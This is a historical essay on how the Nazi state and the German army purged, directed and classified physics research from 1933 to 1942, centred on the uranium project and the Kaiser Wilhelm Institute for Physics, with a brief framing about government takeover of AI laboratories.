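# When governments take over or shut down scientific research: German physics after 1939 and the lessons drawn for AI

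## Who controlled German physics before September 1939?

In September 1939, within weeks of the start of the Second World War, the German army took charge of uranium research. Its weapons development office, the Army Ordnance Office (Heereswaffenamt), made the work secret and put one of its own physicists at the head of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. Universities kept teaching physics, journals kept publishing it, and groups of scientists in several cities worked on nuclear fission until 1945, without producing a self-sustaining reactor or a bomb. Historians still disagree about how much state control contributed to that failure. People also cite the episode as a precedent when they argue over whether governments should take over the laboratories that build advanced AI, and sometimes describe it as a government shutting down a science.

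That description runs together several things a state can do to research, all of which go by the name of "restriction". A state can dismiss people. The German state forced the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz out of his chair in Berlin because of his Jewish ancestry, and he went on to run a laboratory at the electrical firm Siemens. It can direct work, as the army did when it turned a chemistry institute towards chemical weapons in 1933. Direction of an existing institute, its staff or its programme is a takeover, whether or not the state becomes the legal owner. It can impose secrecy: from 1939 Werner Heisenberg's reports on uranium went first to an army physicist, who decided what the other scientists would read in summary. It can conscript. In 1941 the army called up Paul Müller and Karl-Heinz Höcker, who were doing most of the theoretical work on German reactors, and Müller died in Russia.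 (Reserved status, an exemption for men whose work the authorities judged indispensable, was the usual protection.)

Ownership is a separate matter. The Reich owned its Physical-Technical Institute, the national laboratory for weights and measures, as most states own theirs. A state nationalises an activity when it takes it over from private owners, and it has a monopoly if it then forbids anyone else to carry on that activity. A research ban is a legal prohibition on working in a field. The Allied occupation powers imposed one on applied nuclear physics in Germany in 1946. The National Socialist government never imposed a research ban, even on relativity, which some of its supporters denounced as Jewish.

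### The institutions

Most German physicists outside industry were civil servants, and most of those worked in universities under the Reich Education Ministry. The minister, Bernhard Rust, had wide formal powers but little influence. Hoffmann's study of the physicists' professional association, *Zwischen Autonomie und Anpassung*, quotes Joseph Goebbels complaining in his diary that Rust did nothing and let everything slide. It also repeats a joke of the time, in which "a Rust" was the unit for the interval between a decree and its repeal. Party organisations took on some of the control that Rust failed to exercise. According to *Cassidy's Heisenberg* (Garfield and Cassidy, 1991), the ministry's representative agreed at a conference of university rectors in December 1937 to make "political reliability" a criterion for appointing professors, and to let the organisations of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's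 deputy in the party, judge the candidates.

The Kaiser Wilhelm Society, forerunner of today's Max Planck Society, stood outside the universities and ran elite research institutes with no teaching duties. According to *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (Walker 2005), a history of the physics institute's wartime work, that institute opened in 1917 with Albert Einstein as director and was housed in the attic of his Berlin flat. Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory and president of the Society from 1930, wanted a proper building for it and got one with money from the American Rockefeller Foundation. The foundation had doubts about paying for a laboratory in Hitler's Germany but felt bound by its earlier promise. The institute opened in its new building in 1936 under Peter Debye, a Dutch citizen, with a low-temperature laboratory and a high-voltage installation that had no equal at the time. The army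 took over the institute three years later.

Rust set up the Reich Research Council (Reichsforschungsrat) in March 1937 to plan research centrally, except in aeronautics, which Hermann Göring controlled. Thirteen section heads decided which projects received support. Abraham Esau, a specialist in radio waves, headed the physics section. The Army Ordnance Office answered to the army command, not the Education Ministry. Erich Schumann, who ran its research department from 1934, also held a chair at the University of Berlin. A colleague remembered that Schumann wore a uniform to meet professors and a civilian suit to meet officers, who knew him as Herr Professor.

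The historian Mark Walker argues in *The German Physical Society under National Socialism in Context* that nobody was in charge of German physics, and that nobody at the top had planned to be. Most leading National Socialists did not think science important enough to bring into line as they had the press or the trade unions. Under Hitler, ministries, party offices and armed services competed for authority, and a scientist who had trouble with one of them could look for a patron in another. Walker concedes that observers at the time saw it differently and had good reason to, given what happened in 1933.

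### The purge of 1933

The *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* of 7 April 1933 (English text in German History in Documents and Images) did more than any other measure to change who worked in German physics. Section 3 required civil servants "of non-Aryan descent" to retire. Section 4 allowed the dismissal of anyone whose political past left doubt about his loyalty to the national state. The highest Reich or state authority made these decisions, which could not be appealed. Four days later, the *First Ordinance to Implement the Law* (1933) defined as non-Aryan anyone with at least one non-Aryan parent or grandparent.

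Section 3 exempted officials already in post on 1 August 1914, men who had fought at the front, and those who had lost a father or son in the war. Physicists born much after 1900 could hardly qualify unless their fathers had died in the war, and officials with less than ten years' service also left without a pension. The law therefore did the most harm to the young, who had the most research ahead of them.

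Across the civil service as a whole it removed a minority. In the Prussian justice administration, by the count in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*, 420 of 6,560 judges, prosecutors and officials lost their posts, 128 of them as Jews. Physics had more to lose, and Walker calls the effect on the profession profound. Many physicists who kept their jobs for the moment saw no future in Germany and left. (How far this damaged German science is a question for later, when there are measurements to set against it.)

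Protest achieved nothing. Max Born left quietly and James Franck, a front-line veteran whom the law exempted, resigned in public, but in both cases competent colleagues were ready to fill the chair. Richard Becker taught at Göttingen even though the authorities had moved him there from Berlin against his will. Walker finds the conduct of the best-intentioned men most disturbing. Planck and Heisenberg wanted to rebuild their discipline, so they looked for good physicists who were also "Aryan" enough to appoint, and in doing so they appeared to accept the rule.

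The timing of the purge suggests which institutions the regime cared about. The German Physical Society, the professional association, kept its Jewish members for five more years. Its chairman, Debye, wrote to ask them to resign on 9 December 1938, a month after the Night of Broken Glass. Hoffmann reports an estimate of about 120 people affected, nearly a tenth of the membership. *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism* (Hoffmann and Walker, 2004) explains that the association did not matter much to science policy, unlike the universities, which the state purged at once.

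Fritz Haber's Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry went through both dismissals and a takeover. Haber had won the Nobel Prize for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air and had led Germany's chemical weapons programme in the First World War. His institute employed an unusually large number of Jewish scientists, and the authorities ordered him to dismiss almost all his staff. Haber could have stayed because he had held his post since before 1914, but he dismissed the staff and then resigned, in a letter that Hentschel's document collection *Physics and national socialism* (1996) dates to 30 April 1933. The Army Ordnance Office, which wanted the institute for chemical weapons research, promptly installed its own temporary director.

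Walker finds that the Kaiser Wilhelm Society calmed down once Peter Adolf Thiessen, a scientist it could accept, replaced the army's choice of director, even though Thiessen kept the institute on weapons work. The Society was defending its right to choose directors of a certain standing and did not object to the research. It took the same position in 1939, when the army moved to take over the physics institute.

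Haber died in exile in 1934. When Planck held a memorial for him a year later, the Education Ministry forbade everyone under its authority to attend. The professors stayed away, though some sent their wives. Planck still presided, and Otto Hahn, director of the Society's chemistry institute, spoke. By Hoffmann and Walker's account, a representative of the armed forces spoke too. The ministry's power over professors did not extend to the Society or the army. The two historians regard the ceremony as the high point of public dissent by scientists under Hitler.

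### "German Physics"

The attack on the content of physics came from physicists. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had both won the Nobel Prize for experimental work and had supported Hitler when his prospects looked poor. Lenard's quarrel with Einstein began over science, then became nationalist and later anti-Semitic. According to Scientific American's *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein's "Jewish Science"*, he lacked the mathematics to follow relativity or quantum theory and concluded that they were nonsense. In his textbook *German Physics*, he gave this conclusion a racial basis. German History in Documents and Images' *Philipp Lenard, Excerpt from German Physics* summarises his argument that "the German" could observe nature without preconceptions but Jews could not, because they belonged to no national body.

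Stark also wanted power over the field. In 1933 the interior minister made him president of the Physical-Technical Institute, against the advice of every expert the ministry had consulted. He later also became president of the German Research Foundation, the main source of grants. At the physicists' annual meeting in Würzburg in September 1933, he announced that his institute would become the central organ of German physics and that a general editor would supervise everything the discipline published. Max von Laue, the outgoing chairman of the Physical Society, had spoken before him about the trial of Galileo, and the audience understood the parallel with their own situation. The members elected an industrial physicist as the next chairman, and Laue later recalled that Stark had received two votes. Stark retaliated by evicting the Society from its offices in his institute and forbidding his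 staff to lecture at its meetings.

Stark made enemies in the party faster than allies. By 1936 he had lost the Research Foundation and control of his own institute's budget, and in 1939 he had to retire. Walker shows that most physics journals stayed remarkably free of politics. Authors went on discussing relativity and citing Einstein, and adherents of German Physics who published in the professional journals had to confine themselves to old-fashioned physics and keep the ideology for a periodical of their own. Walker thinks Stark could have changed what physics Germans did if he had kept control of the grants and gained control of the journals. The critics of relativity never persuaded the majority of specialists, but *General relativity and the growth of a sub-discipline "gravitation"* (2016) raises the possibility that they put young scientists off entering the field.

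Heisenberg was the campaign's chief remaining target. He was not Jewish or a party member, he had won the Nobel Prize for quantum mechanics, and Arnold Sommerfeld wanted Heisenberg to succeed him in Munich, in one of the country's leading chairs of theoretical physics. When the party newspaper, the *Völkischer Beobachter*, ran an article on "German and Jewish physics" in 1936, Heisenberg replied in the paper. He wrote that relativity and quantum theory "have been forced upon research by Nature", in a passage that *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reproduces. Stark answered him in the same issue. In July 1937 *Das Schwarze Korps*, the weekly of the SS, called Heisenberg a "white Jew", meaning a gentile with a Jewish mind.

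That was dangerous because the SS also controlled the secret police. Heisenberg appealed to its chief, Heinrich Himmler, and the SS investigated his loyalty and interrogated him. His mother knew Himmler's mother and used the connection to pass on a letter. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, this family channel ended the attacks, but the dates suggest that it was not enough by itself. Himmler cleared Heisenberg on 21 July 1938, a year after the article and nine days after Ludwig Prandtl, the country's foremost aerodynamicist, wrote to him on Heisenberg's behalf. In the letter, which Hoffmann and Walker quote, Prandtl sneered at inferior "non-Aryan" researchers and called Einstein insufferable as a person, but insisted that he was a first-class physicist whose results could not be cut out of physics without destroying what others had built on them. Himmler accepted much the same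 distinction and advised Heisenberg to keep the science apart from the scientist when he taught. Heisenberg still did not get the Munich chair, which went to Wilhelm Müller, the candidate of German Physics.

It was one of the movement's last successes. On 15 November 1940 Wolfgang Finkelnburg, a young physicist who was acting head of the party's lecturers' league at his university in Darmstadt, brought the two camps to Munich for a debate that participants nicknamed a "religious disputation". The adherents of German Physics had to concede that theoretical physics was a necessary part of the discipline and that special relativity and quantum mechanics belonged to it. Hoffmann dates the movement's final retreat from that day. Within two years physicists were again influencing appointments, and a theorist received a chair at Munich's technical university.

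After the war Finkelnburg called this struggle a page of glory for German physics. Hoffmann instead sees professional damage control by men who otherwise avoided any conflict with the government, and the record supports him. When Carl Ramsauer, the Physical Society's new chairman, complained to the Education Ministry in 1942 about the neglect of theory, he granted that the struggle "against the Jew Einstein" was justified and objected only that it had spread to all of modern physics. Goebbels read the memorandum and gave weight to its argument that the Americans had overtaken Germany, as the air and submarine war showed. Physicists regained control of their subject by promising to be useful, and they found patrons who, as Walker puts it, "expected something in return".

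### Fission, and two routes to an explosive

By then nuclear physics had a great deal to offer. An atomic nucleus consists of protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. The number of protons determines the element, and uranium has 92. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which has 146 neutrons, but 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, which has 143. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical because their nuclei have the same charge.

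A neutron can enter a nucleus easily because it has no charge and so isn't repelled. In December 1938 Hahn and his colleague Fritz Strassmann, who had been bombarding uranium with neutrons at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry, found that the products included barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled Germany that summer, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split in two. This splitting, called fission, releases tens of millions of times as much energy as a chemical reaction between two atoms, along with two or three new neutrons.

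Those neutrons make a chain reaction possible. Let *k* be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction continues at a steady rate, as a reactor requires, and physicists call this state critical. If *k* is above 1, the reaction grows, and a single initial fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th generation. With *k* = 2, the eightieth generation alone would split about 1.2 × 10²⁴ nuclei, or nearly half a kilogram of uranium-235. In a bomb, eighty generations take about a millionth of a second.

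In a lump of natural uranium, *k* stays below 1. The neutrons start out fast, and as they slow down most of them pass through speeds at which uranium-238 absorbs them without splitting. Neutrons that slow below those speeds without being absorbed split uranium-235 very readily. The remedy is a moderator, a material of light atoms that slows neutrons by collision and absorbs few of them. Heisenberg worked out the theory for the army in two reports, of December 1939 and February 1940, which Walker summarises. Heavy water, in which the rare isotope deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, would work as a moderator, and so would very pure graphite. Ordinary water would work only if the share of uranium-235 were first raised, a process called enrichment. The chemist Paul Harteck had added the practical improvement of keeping the uranium and the moderator in separate pieces, so that neutrons do most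 of their slowing down away from the uranium-238.

A reactor of this kind produces heat. An explosive needs nearly pure material that fast neutrons can split. One of the two ways to get it is to enrich uranium until it is almost pure uranium-235, which Heisenberg told the army would be several powers of ten more powerful than existing explosives. Enrichment is difficult because chemical methods cannot separate the isotopes, so the plant has to repeatedly exploit a mass difference of little more than one per cent.

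The other route required building a working reactor first. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a young theorist at the Berlin physics institute, pointed out in July 1940 that the neutrons lost to uranium-238 were not wasted. A nucleus that captures one changes by steps into a new element, which in Walker's account was element 94, now called plutonium. It would explode as uranium-235 does, and because it is a different element, it would be far easier to separate from the uranium around it.

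Little of this rested on secret knowledge. Heisenberg based his analysis on published fission experiments by French and American groups and on a published theory by Niels Bohr and John Wheeler. As Walker remarks, none of the scientists had openly mentioned weapons in their publications, but most of their colleagues, in Germany and abroad, could infer that the work had implications for weapons.

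## What did the German state do to physics research in 1939?

In 1939 the German army took over research on nuclear fission, made it secret and chose who would direct it. It did not close down physics, or even nuclear physics. Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, puts the number of scientists involved at little more than seventy to a hundred at any time. Most of them stayed in the universities and institutes where they already worked, and according to Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, they remained civilians on their normal salaries. (Popp and de Klerk also hold that the scientists deliberately avoided success, which other historians dispute, but their chronology of 1939 does not depend on it.)

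### The April letters

In March 1939 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie reported that fission releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction requires. Within weeks German scientists were offering the idea to the state. Georg Joos, the professor of physics at Göttingen, and his assistant Wilhelm Hanle wrote to the Education Ministry after Hanle gave a talk on the subject. Paul Harteck, who worked in Hamburg and advised the army on explosives, wrote to the Army Ordnance Office on 24 April that fission might yield a very powerful explosive. A little later Nikolaus Riehl, who headed a research department at the Auer Company, a trader in uranium and gas masks, also approached the army.

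Kant points out that none of these men had any connection with the National Socialist movement. He suspects they were motivated by patriotism and ambition in varying proportions, and in Riehl's case by business. Harteck said in 1967 that pure science got no support in those days. "The War Office had the money and so we went to them," he said.

The ministry passed the Göttingen letter to Abraham Esau, head of physics at its Reich Research Council, who called a meeting of experts. They set up a working group for nuclear physics, nicknamed the Uranium Club (Uranverein). Popp and de Klerk date the meeting to 24 April, while other accounts give 29 April. The later date is more plausible because Joos and Hanle wrote the letter on 22 April, a Saturday. A meeting on the 24th would have left only a weekend for the ministry to forward the letter and for Esau to assemble his experts. Harteck's letter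 to the army is also dated the 24th, so someone may have confused the two.

Esau began to collect laboratory equipment, found some uranium and secured a ban on exporting uranium compounds. Germany had mined only about a tonne of radium and uranium a year until 1938, when it gained the Joachimsthal mines by annexing the Sudetenland. The ban restricted trade but left German physicists free to experiment with uranium and publish what they found.

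### Flügge's article and the army's new section

Two months later, on 9 June, the scientific journal *Die Naturwissenschaften* openly published an article by Siegfried Flügge, a theorist at Otto Hahn's institute, on whether engineers could use the energy in atomic nuclei. Flügge predicted that a chain reaction in uranium would cause an explosion comparable to a volcanic eruption, and he discussed at length whether natural ore deposits might blow up. In August a Berlin newspaper, the *Deutsche Allgemeine Zeitung*, printed a simplified version.

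Flügge was wrong about the ore, since natural uranium cannot explode, but Popp and de Klerk credit only Lise Meitner, by then in Sweden, with noticing the article's faults. General Karl Becker, the head of the Army Ordnance Office, called a meeting about the article with Esau and Max Planck. The newspaper version still appeared, and nobody in the National Socialist leadership seems to have been excited by the prospect of an artificial volcano. As late as August 1939, people in Germany could still discuss fission openly.

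Meanwhile, on 15 June, the Army Ordnance Office had founded its own section for nuclear physics under Kurt Diebner, a physicist who had worked for the office since 1934. Historians differ on when the army became interested. According to Kant, the army seemed indifferent at first, collected information after Harteck's letter and decided to take up the uranium problem seriously only in August, after Flügge's article. In Popp and de Klerk's account, Erich Schumann, the head of the office's research department, reacted as soon as the French result appeared. He told his staff to gather everything published on fission, keep in touch with the nuclear physics institutes and prepare a new section and an experimental site at Gottow, south of Berlin.

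The dates support Popp and de Klerk, at least on the section. The army had probably decided to set it up before Flügge published, since six days is a short time to read an article and found a government office. But Harteck waited four months for an answer to his letter, which suggests little urgency. Even so, when the war broke out, Germany had the only military research effort on fission, according to the American Institute of Physics' *fission research*.

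### The army pushes the civilians out

Through the early summer the German state had two uranium projects, a civilian one under Esau and a military one under Diebner. The army ended this arrangement about ten days before the invasion of Poland. It drafted the Göttingen physicists, who were the core of Esau's group, and took their materials and equipment, which Popp and de Klerk call "brute force". It also ordered the Reich Research Council to halt its work on nuclear energy, and ignored Esau's protest that the discovery was too recent to justify such a step. This was the closest thing to a shutdown in 1939, though the army stopped another state office's project in order to run the research itself. Harteck received a favourable reply in the same few days, on 22 August.

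The army had used conscription to break up one uranium club, and it now used conscription to assemble another. Kant stresses that it summoned the scientists by military call-up rather than inviting them. Hahn, Flügge and the experimental physicists Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger were among those who met in Berlin on 16 September. Erich Bagge, a young Leipzig physicist who had become Diebner's assistant, later recalled that they were to establish beyond doubt whether nuclear energy was feasible. A negative answer would be as valuable as a positive one, because the enemy would not be able to use it either.

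Bagge and Diebner drew up a work plan, dated 20 September, and a larger meeting followed on the 26th, this time with Bagge's former teacher, Werner Heisenberg. Some of the experimenters did not welcome theorists, and the tension lasted through the war. The participants asked Heisenberg to work out the theory of a uranium reactor. Groups at the universities would take on particular questions, and the army would requisition the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics and make it the centre of the project.

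According to Bagge and Diebner's later account, their head of department said in his opening speech that the technical use of nuclear energy was of military interest, including for new weapons. Kant thinks it would be naive to suppose the scientists did not take this to include a bomb. But he does not regard the project as a bomb programme at that stage, because nobody yet knew whether a chain reaction would work.

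The summoned scientists did not become soldiers. Heisenberg had told his dean in Leipzig that he had been called up to Berlin. A few days later, on the day of the second meeting, he wrote to the dean that the office concerned had allowed him to stay in Leipzig until further notice. He kept his chair there and travelled to Berlin.

### The end of open publication

That autumn German scientists also stopped publishing openly on fission. Popp and de Klerk attribute this to "governmental action" and contrast it with the United States, where scientists agreed among themselves in mid-1940 to ask journals to hold papers back. They do not identify the order or the office that issued it, so the best guide to its scope is what Germans could publish afterwards.

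The army stamped most of the uranium project's reports secret, but it released several of them to journals after a delay. In 1942 it let Kurt Starke, a chemist at Hahn's institute, publish his detection of element 93, which forms from uranium and decays into element 94, the possible explosive. Hahn and Fritz Strassmann later received permission to publish their work on separating element 93. Popp and de Klerk find Starke's release strange, and it is, if the purpose was to conceal the route to a weapon. Scientists needed official permission to publish, and they sometimes got it. This was classification rather than a research ban, because the work continued with the army's encouragement.

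Foreign literature continued to arrive. The Germans learned from an American article that element 94 was the one to look for. The article reached Berlin a little late, in July or August 1940.

There is little sign that the order changed physics outside fission. The journals kept appearing, and authors continued to discuss modern theory in them. The evidence about teaching in the first autumn of the war is less direct. Hoffmann's *Peter Debye (1884–1966). Ein Dossier* (2006) shows that the University of Berlin still issued lecture lists in the winter of 1944/45. Such lists show which professors the university counted on its staff, but not how many students attended. Physics certainly lost students and assistants to the war, but so did every other subject, and physicists with reserved status were better protected than most.

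The German Physical Society also carried on, under tighter political control. Shortly before the war it had sent the Education Ministry a draft of new statutes. The outbreak of fighting delayed the reply, and the society's board adopted the approved version on 1 June 1940. The statutes introduced the "leader principle", excluded Jews from membership and gave the ministry a say in important decisions and appointments. The ministry had made the draft stricter by requiring that a German member's wife also qualify for citizenship under the racial laws.

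At the same board meeting, a member of the party faction proposed Esau as the next chairman. The acting chairman, Jonathan Zenneck, replied that Esau had too many other duties. The board agreed by a large majority and nominated the industrial physicist Carl Ramsauer, whom the members elected that September. The physicists thus kept the party's candidate from leading their association, even though the state could dictate who was allowed to belong to it.

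### The seizure of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics

The army exerted more power over the physics institute in Berlin than over any university. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society had begun to steer the institute towards war work before the army claimed it. On 16 September, the day of the first army meeting, the Society's general secretary, Ernst Telschow, wrote to the institute's director, Peter Debye, that research should now concentrate on matters of military and economic importance to the war. Telschow added, in aKpassage Walker quotes, that Debye should interpret this in the widest sense and take account of cooperation with firms that had war contracts. Those instructions would have left a director considerable freedom.

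In October the army told Telschow that it was requisitioning the institute. From then on, Hoffmann writes, the Army Ordnance Office would decide what research the institute did and who could work there.

That was a problem for Debye, who was Dutch. When he accepted the post, he had obtained the Dutch queen's permission to work for a foreign state and a letter signed by the education minister, Bernhard Rust, promising that nobody would ask him to become German. According to Debye's own account, which Reiding (2010) reproduces in *Peter Debye*, Telschow told him without warning that he could no longer enter the laboratory unless he took German citizenship. Debye refused. Rust's ministry then advised him to stay at home and write a book.

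According to Hoffmann, Debye could either exchange his Dutch citizenship for German and take part in the war research, or remain Dutch and lose the directorship. Nobody told him what the research was, but Hoffmann is sure that he knew. Kant lists Debye as a member of Esau's club, whose purpose was to work on fission, so he had good reason to know.

Debye refused to change his nationality, but he negotiated a leave of absence instead of being dismissed. According to a file note of 17 October 1939, the Society would grant him leave at the request of the Education Ministry and the army high command. The leave initially ran to 31 August 1940, and the authorities extended it to 31 March 1941. They then refused to extend it indefinitely and classed him as on unpaid leave until the end of the war. He formally remained the institute's director throughout, and Berlin's lecture lists included his name,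 marked "on leave", through the last winter of the war.

In the autumn of 1938 Cornell University had invited Debye to give a series of lectures. Reiding quotes a letter of 28 August 1939, before the invasion of Poland, in which Debye hoped to reach America in the first week of February. The army's demand therefore did not cause the journey, though it was probably why he did not come back. In January 1940 he assured his deputy, Max von Laue, that there was no question of giving up the institute. He sailed from Genoa on the 23rd.

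Hoffmann has found no direct proof that Debye already regarded his departure as emigration, but notes that Debye's son had gone to America the previous summer and that his wife left for Switzerland in March. By November 1940, Cornell had made Debye head of its chemistry department. The *Manchester Guardian*, in an article preserved in Papers Past's *Timely Topics*, called his departure the most serious single blow that German science had recently received. A British newspaper had a motive to say this in wartime, but Germany had lost a Nobel laureate, and although no racial law or political quarrel required it, the army had wanted a German in charge of a secret project.

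The army installed Diebner in his place. The Society considered Diebner well below the scientific standard for a Kaiser Wilhelm director and wanted to be rid of him, but Walker finds that it had no reservations about the institute turning to nuclear energy and nuclear weapons. Some staff also objected on political grounds. Karl Wirtz, who ran reactor experiments there, remembered his horror at having "Nazis in the institute". Heisenberg's appointment as scientific adviser calmed the physicists, though the army kept formal command.

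Accounts differ on when the army took over the institute. Walker places the takeover immediately after the outbreak of war, when the army rushed to secure a monopoly on fission research. Popp and de Klerk write that the army seized half of the institute on 17 January 1940, after five months of negotiations with the Society. The two accounts probably describe different stages of the same event. The takeover was decided at the September meeting, the Society learned of it in October and agreed within weeks to put Debye on leave, and the formal seizure followed in January, as he was leaving for Genoa. The five months are hard to fit into this sequence because negotiations would have had to start in mid-August, about two months before the army, by Kant's account, told the Society what it intended.

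Some physics remained in civilian hands even in the one institute that the army requisitioned for uranium research. Laue and the spectroscopist Hermann Schüler kept their departments under the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, and Ludwig Bewilogua, a low-temperature physicist who had been Debye's assistant, became the administrative head of the civilian part of the institute.

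## How did army control of uranium research work in practice?

From autumn 1939 to early 1942, the Army Ordnance Office supplied the uranium project with materials, collected its results and decided who could read them. It left most scientific choices to the scientists, who went on working in their own laboratories. Even at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, the army's authority rested on a contract. According to the Max Planck Society's *Übersichten zum deutschen Uranprojekt*, a directory and chronology of the project, officials discussed a draft of it on 24 October 1939, and the army took charge on 22 January 1940. Popp and de Klerk date the seizure five days earlier. The draft gave the armed forces use of the institute, which changed who directed the research without transferring ownership of the laboratory.

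Kurt Diebner, the army's physicist, managed the institute. But according to July 1941 minutes of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's senate, quoted by Kant, Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg were in charge of the main scientific direction, and the army paid a considerable part of the budget.

### A small project

The project's staff of fewer than a hundred worked in 22 institutes in 12 cities. Nearly all of them kept their existing posts, so the army had to pay only for materials and equipment. Popp and de Klerk put the total cost from 1939 to 1945 at about 10 million Reichsmarks, or two million dollars, a thousandth of what the United States spent on its bomb. At Leipzig, where Heisenberg designed a series of reactor experiments, the group consisted of the physicist Robert Döpel, his wife, who was a lawyer, and one technician. About three quarters of the project's work was basic science, mostly measuring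 nuclear data, judging by reviews that German scientists wrote for the Allies after the war.

The uranium project was a minor concern of the army office that ran it. Diebner's section had at most ten people, in an organisation of about 5,000. General Becker, who had taken an interest in research, killed himself in April 1940, and his successor, Emil Leeb, had no particular interest in it. Erich Schumann, the head of the research department, used to call the project "atomic nonsense". Diebner therefore had little support from his superiors when he needed staff or supplies.

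The army never put an industrial company in charge of building a reactor, though some companies worked as suppliers or collaborators on particular tasks. Popp and de Klerk say that only the Auer Company, which processed the uranium, took part. But the Max Planck Society lists several others, including the engineering firm Bamag-Meguin, which built vessels for the reactor experiments, and the Leuna chemical works, which helped Paul Harteck with an experiment in 1940.

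The army claimed a monopoly on fission research in 1939, but another minister with his own budget could ignore it. The Post Office Minister, Wilhelm Ohnesorge, supported uranium research at his ministry's own institute and at the private Berlin laboratory of the inventor Manfred von Ardenne. Kant regards this group as separate from the Uranium Club, partly because most scientists looked down on Ardenne, although the two groups had contacts. In August 1941 Fritz Houtermans, a theorist on Ardenne's staff, wrote a report on chain reactions which predicted that elements heavier than uranium could also supply nuclear energy.

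### Ten typed copies

Scientists sent the Army Ordnance Office ten copies of their results, typed with carbon paper. They had to add the graphs and formulae to each copy by hand. Walter Kadow, an official in the research department, was responsible for collecting, distributing and evaluating the reports. From time to time the army bound several together in a booklet for the other groups.

Early in 1940 the army ordered the groups to keep their results secret even from one another, and reserved the right to decide which reports to share. This was a form of compartmentalisation, in which each worker in a secret project gets only the information needed for their own task. According to Popp and de Klerk, the policy isolated the groups too much. They write that the groups did not interact and had few occasions to discuss anything, and that the army never brought together those working on the same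 problem to compare progress and concentrate on the best approach.

The Max Planck Society's chronology suggests the separation was less complete. On 13 and 14 March 1941 the Uranium Club held a conference at the Berlin physics institute, where Heisenberg reported on the reactor experiments in Berlin and Leipzig, and Hahn reported on the search for elements beyond uranium. From November the institute held secret colloquia on nuclear physics. Heisenberg also knew the reactor work in both cities because he supervised it. The leading scientists could learn a good deal about one another's results. The rule probably restricted two other groups more: people outside Berlin, who depended on Diebner's summaries, and junior staff who were not invited to the conferences.

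Politics also discouraged open discussion. Karl Wirtz recalled that the groups lacked confidence in one another and that the scientists and the authorities did not trust each other. Some members of the Uranium Club supported National Socialism and others did not, so even without the order of 1940, a physicist in Hamburg or Vienna might have hesitated to criticise the programme if he did not know the official line.

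The scientists themselves enforced secrecy towards foreigners. In March 1941 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker went to occupied Copenhagen to lecture and visited Niels Bohr's institute. His report on the trip, which Walker prints, says that Bohr evidently did not know the Germans were working on nuclear energy, and that Weizsäcker had naturally encouraged him in this belief. Weizsäcker brought back offprints and manuscripts from the institute and photographs of the most important papers in the American *Physical Review*. He also arranged for the German legation to keep copying the journal. But in April the émigré physicist Rudolf Ladenburg told a colleague in America that a traveller just arrived from Berlin had reported that a large group under Heisenberg was working on a uranium bomb.

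### What the army learned

Within about five months of the army's September meetings, Heisenberg had given it a sound theory of the reactor in two reports. In them he also said that an explosive would require almost pure uranium-235.

Heisenberg was right to insist on purity, but his reason was wrong. Thinking of a bomb as a reactor that explodes, he argued that even a small admixture of uranium-238 would spoil the explosive by capturing neutrons at its resonance, the narrow range of speeds at which that isotope absorbs them especially strongly. That loss matters in a reactor, where neutrons slow down, but in a bomb they cause fission while they are still moving much faster than that. Uranium-238 must be kept out of a bomb because even fast neutrons seldom split it. Paul Müller, a young theorist at the Berlin institute, confirmed the purity requirement in a 1940 report.

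A second error could have killed someone. Heisenberg expected a working reactor to settle at a steady temperature on its own. He reasoned that hotter uranium would absorb more of the neutrons that were slowing down, which would weaken the reaction. That would be true if the neutrons slowed down inside the uranium, but a well-designed reactor separates the uranium from the moderator so that the neutrons slow down in the moderator. It also needs surplus uranium to replace what it uses up, and control rods, which absorb neutrons, to compensate for that surplus. The mistake did no harm because, as Walker notes, the German experiments remained far from a self-sustaining reaction.

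Nobody corrected Heisenberg's mistake before the end of the war. Popp and de Klerk think his reputation kept colleagues from questioning him, and that he had too little interest in the subject to check his work. Secrecy may have made this worse, since it prevented physicists outside the project from reading the reports. There is no evidence, however, that any particular critic would have caught the mistake.

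The second important result was Weizsäcker's report of July 1940 on a new explosive element. Walker identifies it as element 94, but Kant finds that the report discusses only element 93. The Max Planck Society's entry for the report favours Kant, since it gives the substance as "Eka Re", short for eka-rhenium, the name then used for element 93. Weizsäcker had probably worked out the principle independently and learned the right element from the American article that reached Berlin that summer.

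Some time before the summer of 1941, Weizsäcker applied for a patent that correctly described making element 94 in a reactor, separating it chemically from the uranium and using it as an explosive. The explosive would require bringing together enough of the element, "for example in a bomb", that most of the neutrons caused new fissions before they could escape. This is a correct description of a critical mass, though Weizsäcker did not calculate how large it would be. He also discussed practical uses with Diebner and concluded that rocket propulsion would have to wait, while a heat engine and an explosive were urgent.

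By 1941 the army knew from its own scientists that a working reactor could lead to a bomb, but it does not appear to have changed the programme in response. Walker could not find out what happened to the patent application. When Wirtz applied for a reactor patent on the institute's behalf that August, he did not mention explosives. According to Popp and de Klerk, the army's technical survey of February 1942 drew on 135 secret reports, none of which dealt with element 94.

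To study the element, the Germans needed a cyclotron, a particle accelerator that can produce intense beams of neutrons. Germany had no large one working until Walther Bothe finished his in Heidelberg in the autumn of 1944. In July 1940 the army had confiscated Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris, which had a cyclotron under construction. The army sent the German physicist Wolfgang Gentner to get the machine running, but he agreed with Joliot-Curie not to let anyone use it for military purposes. A technician made sure it was out of order whenever a member of the Uranium Club wanted to use it. The authorities eventually recalled Gentner for being too friendly, but his successor took the same approach.

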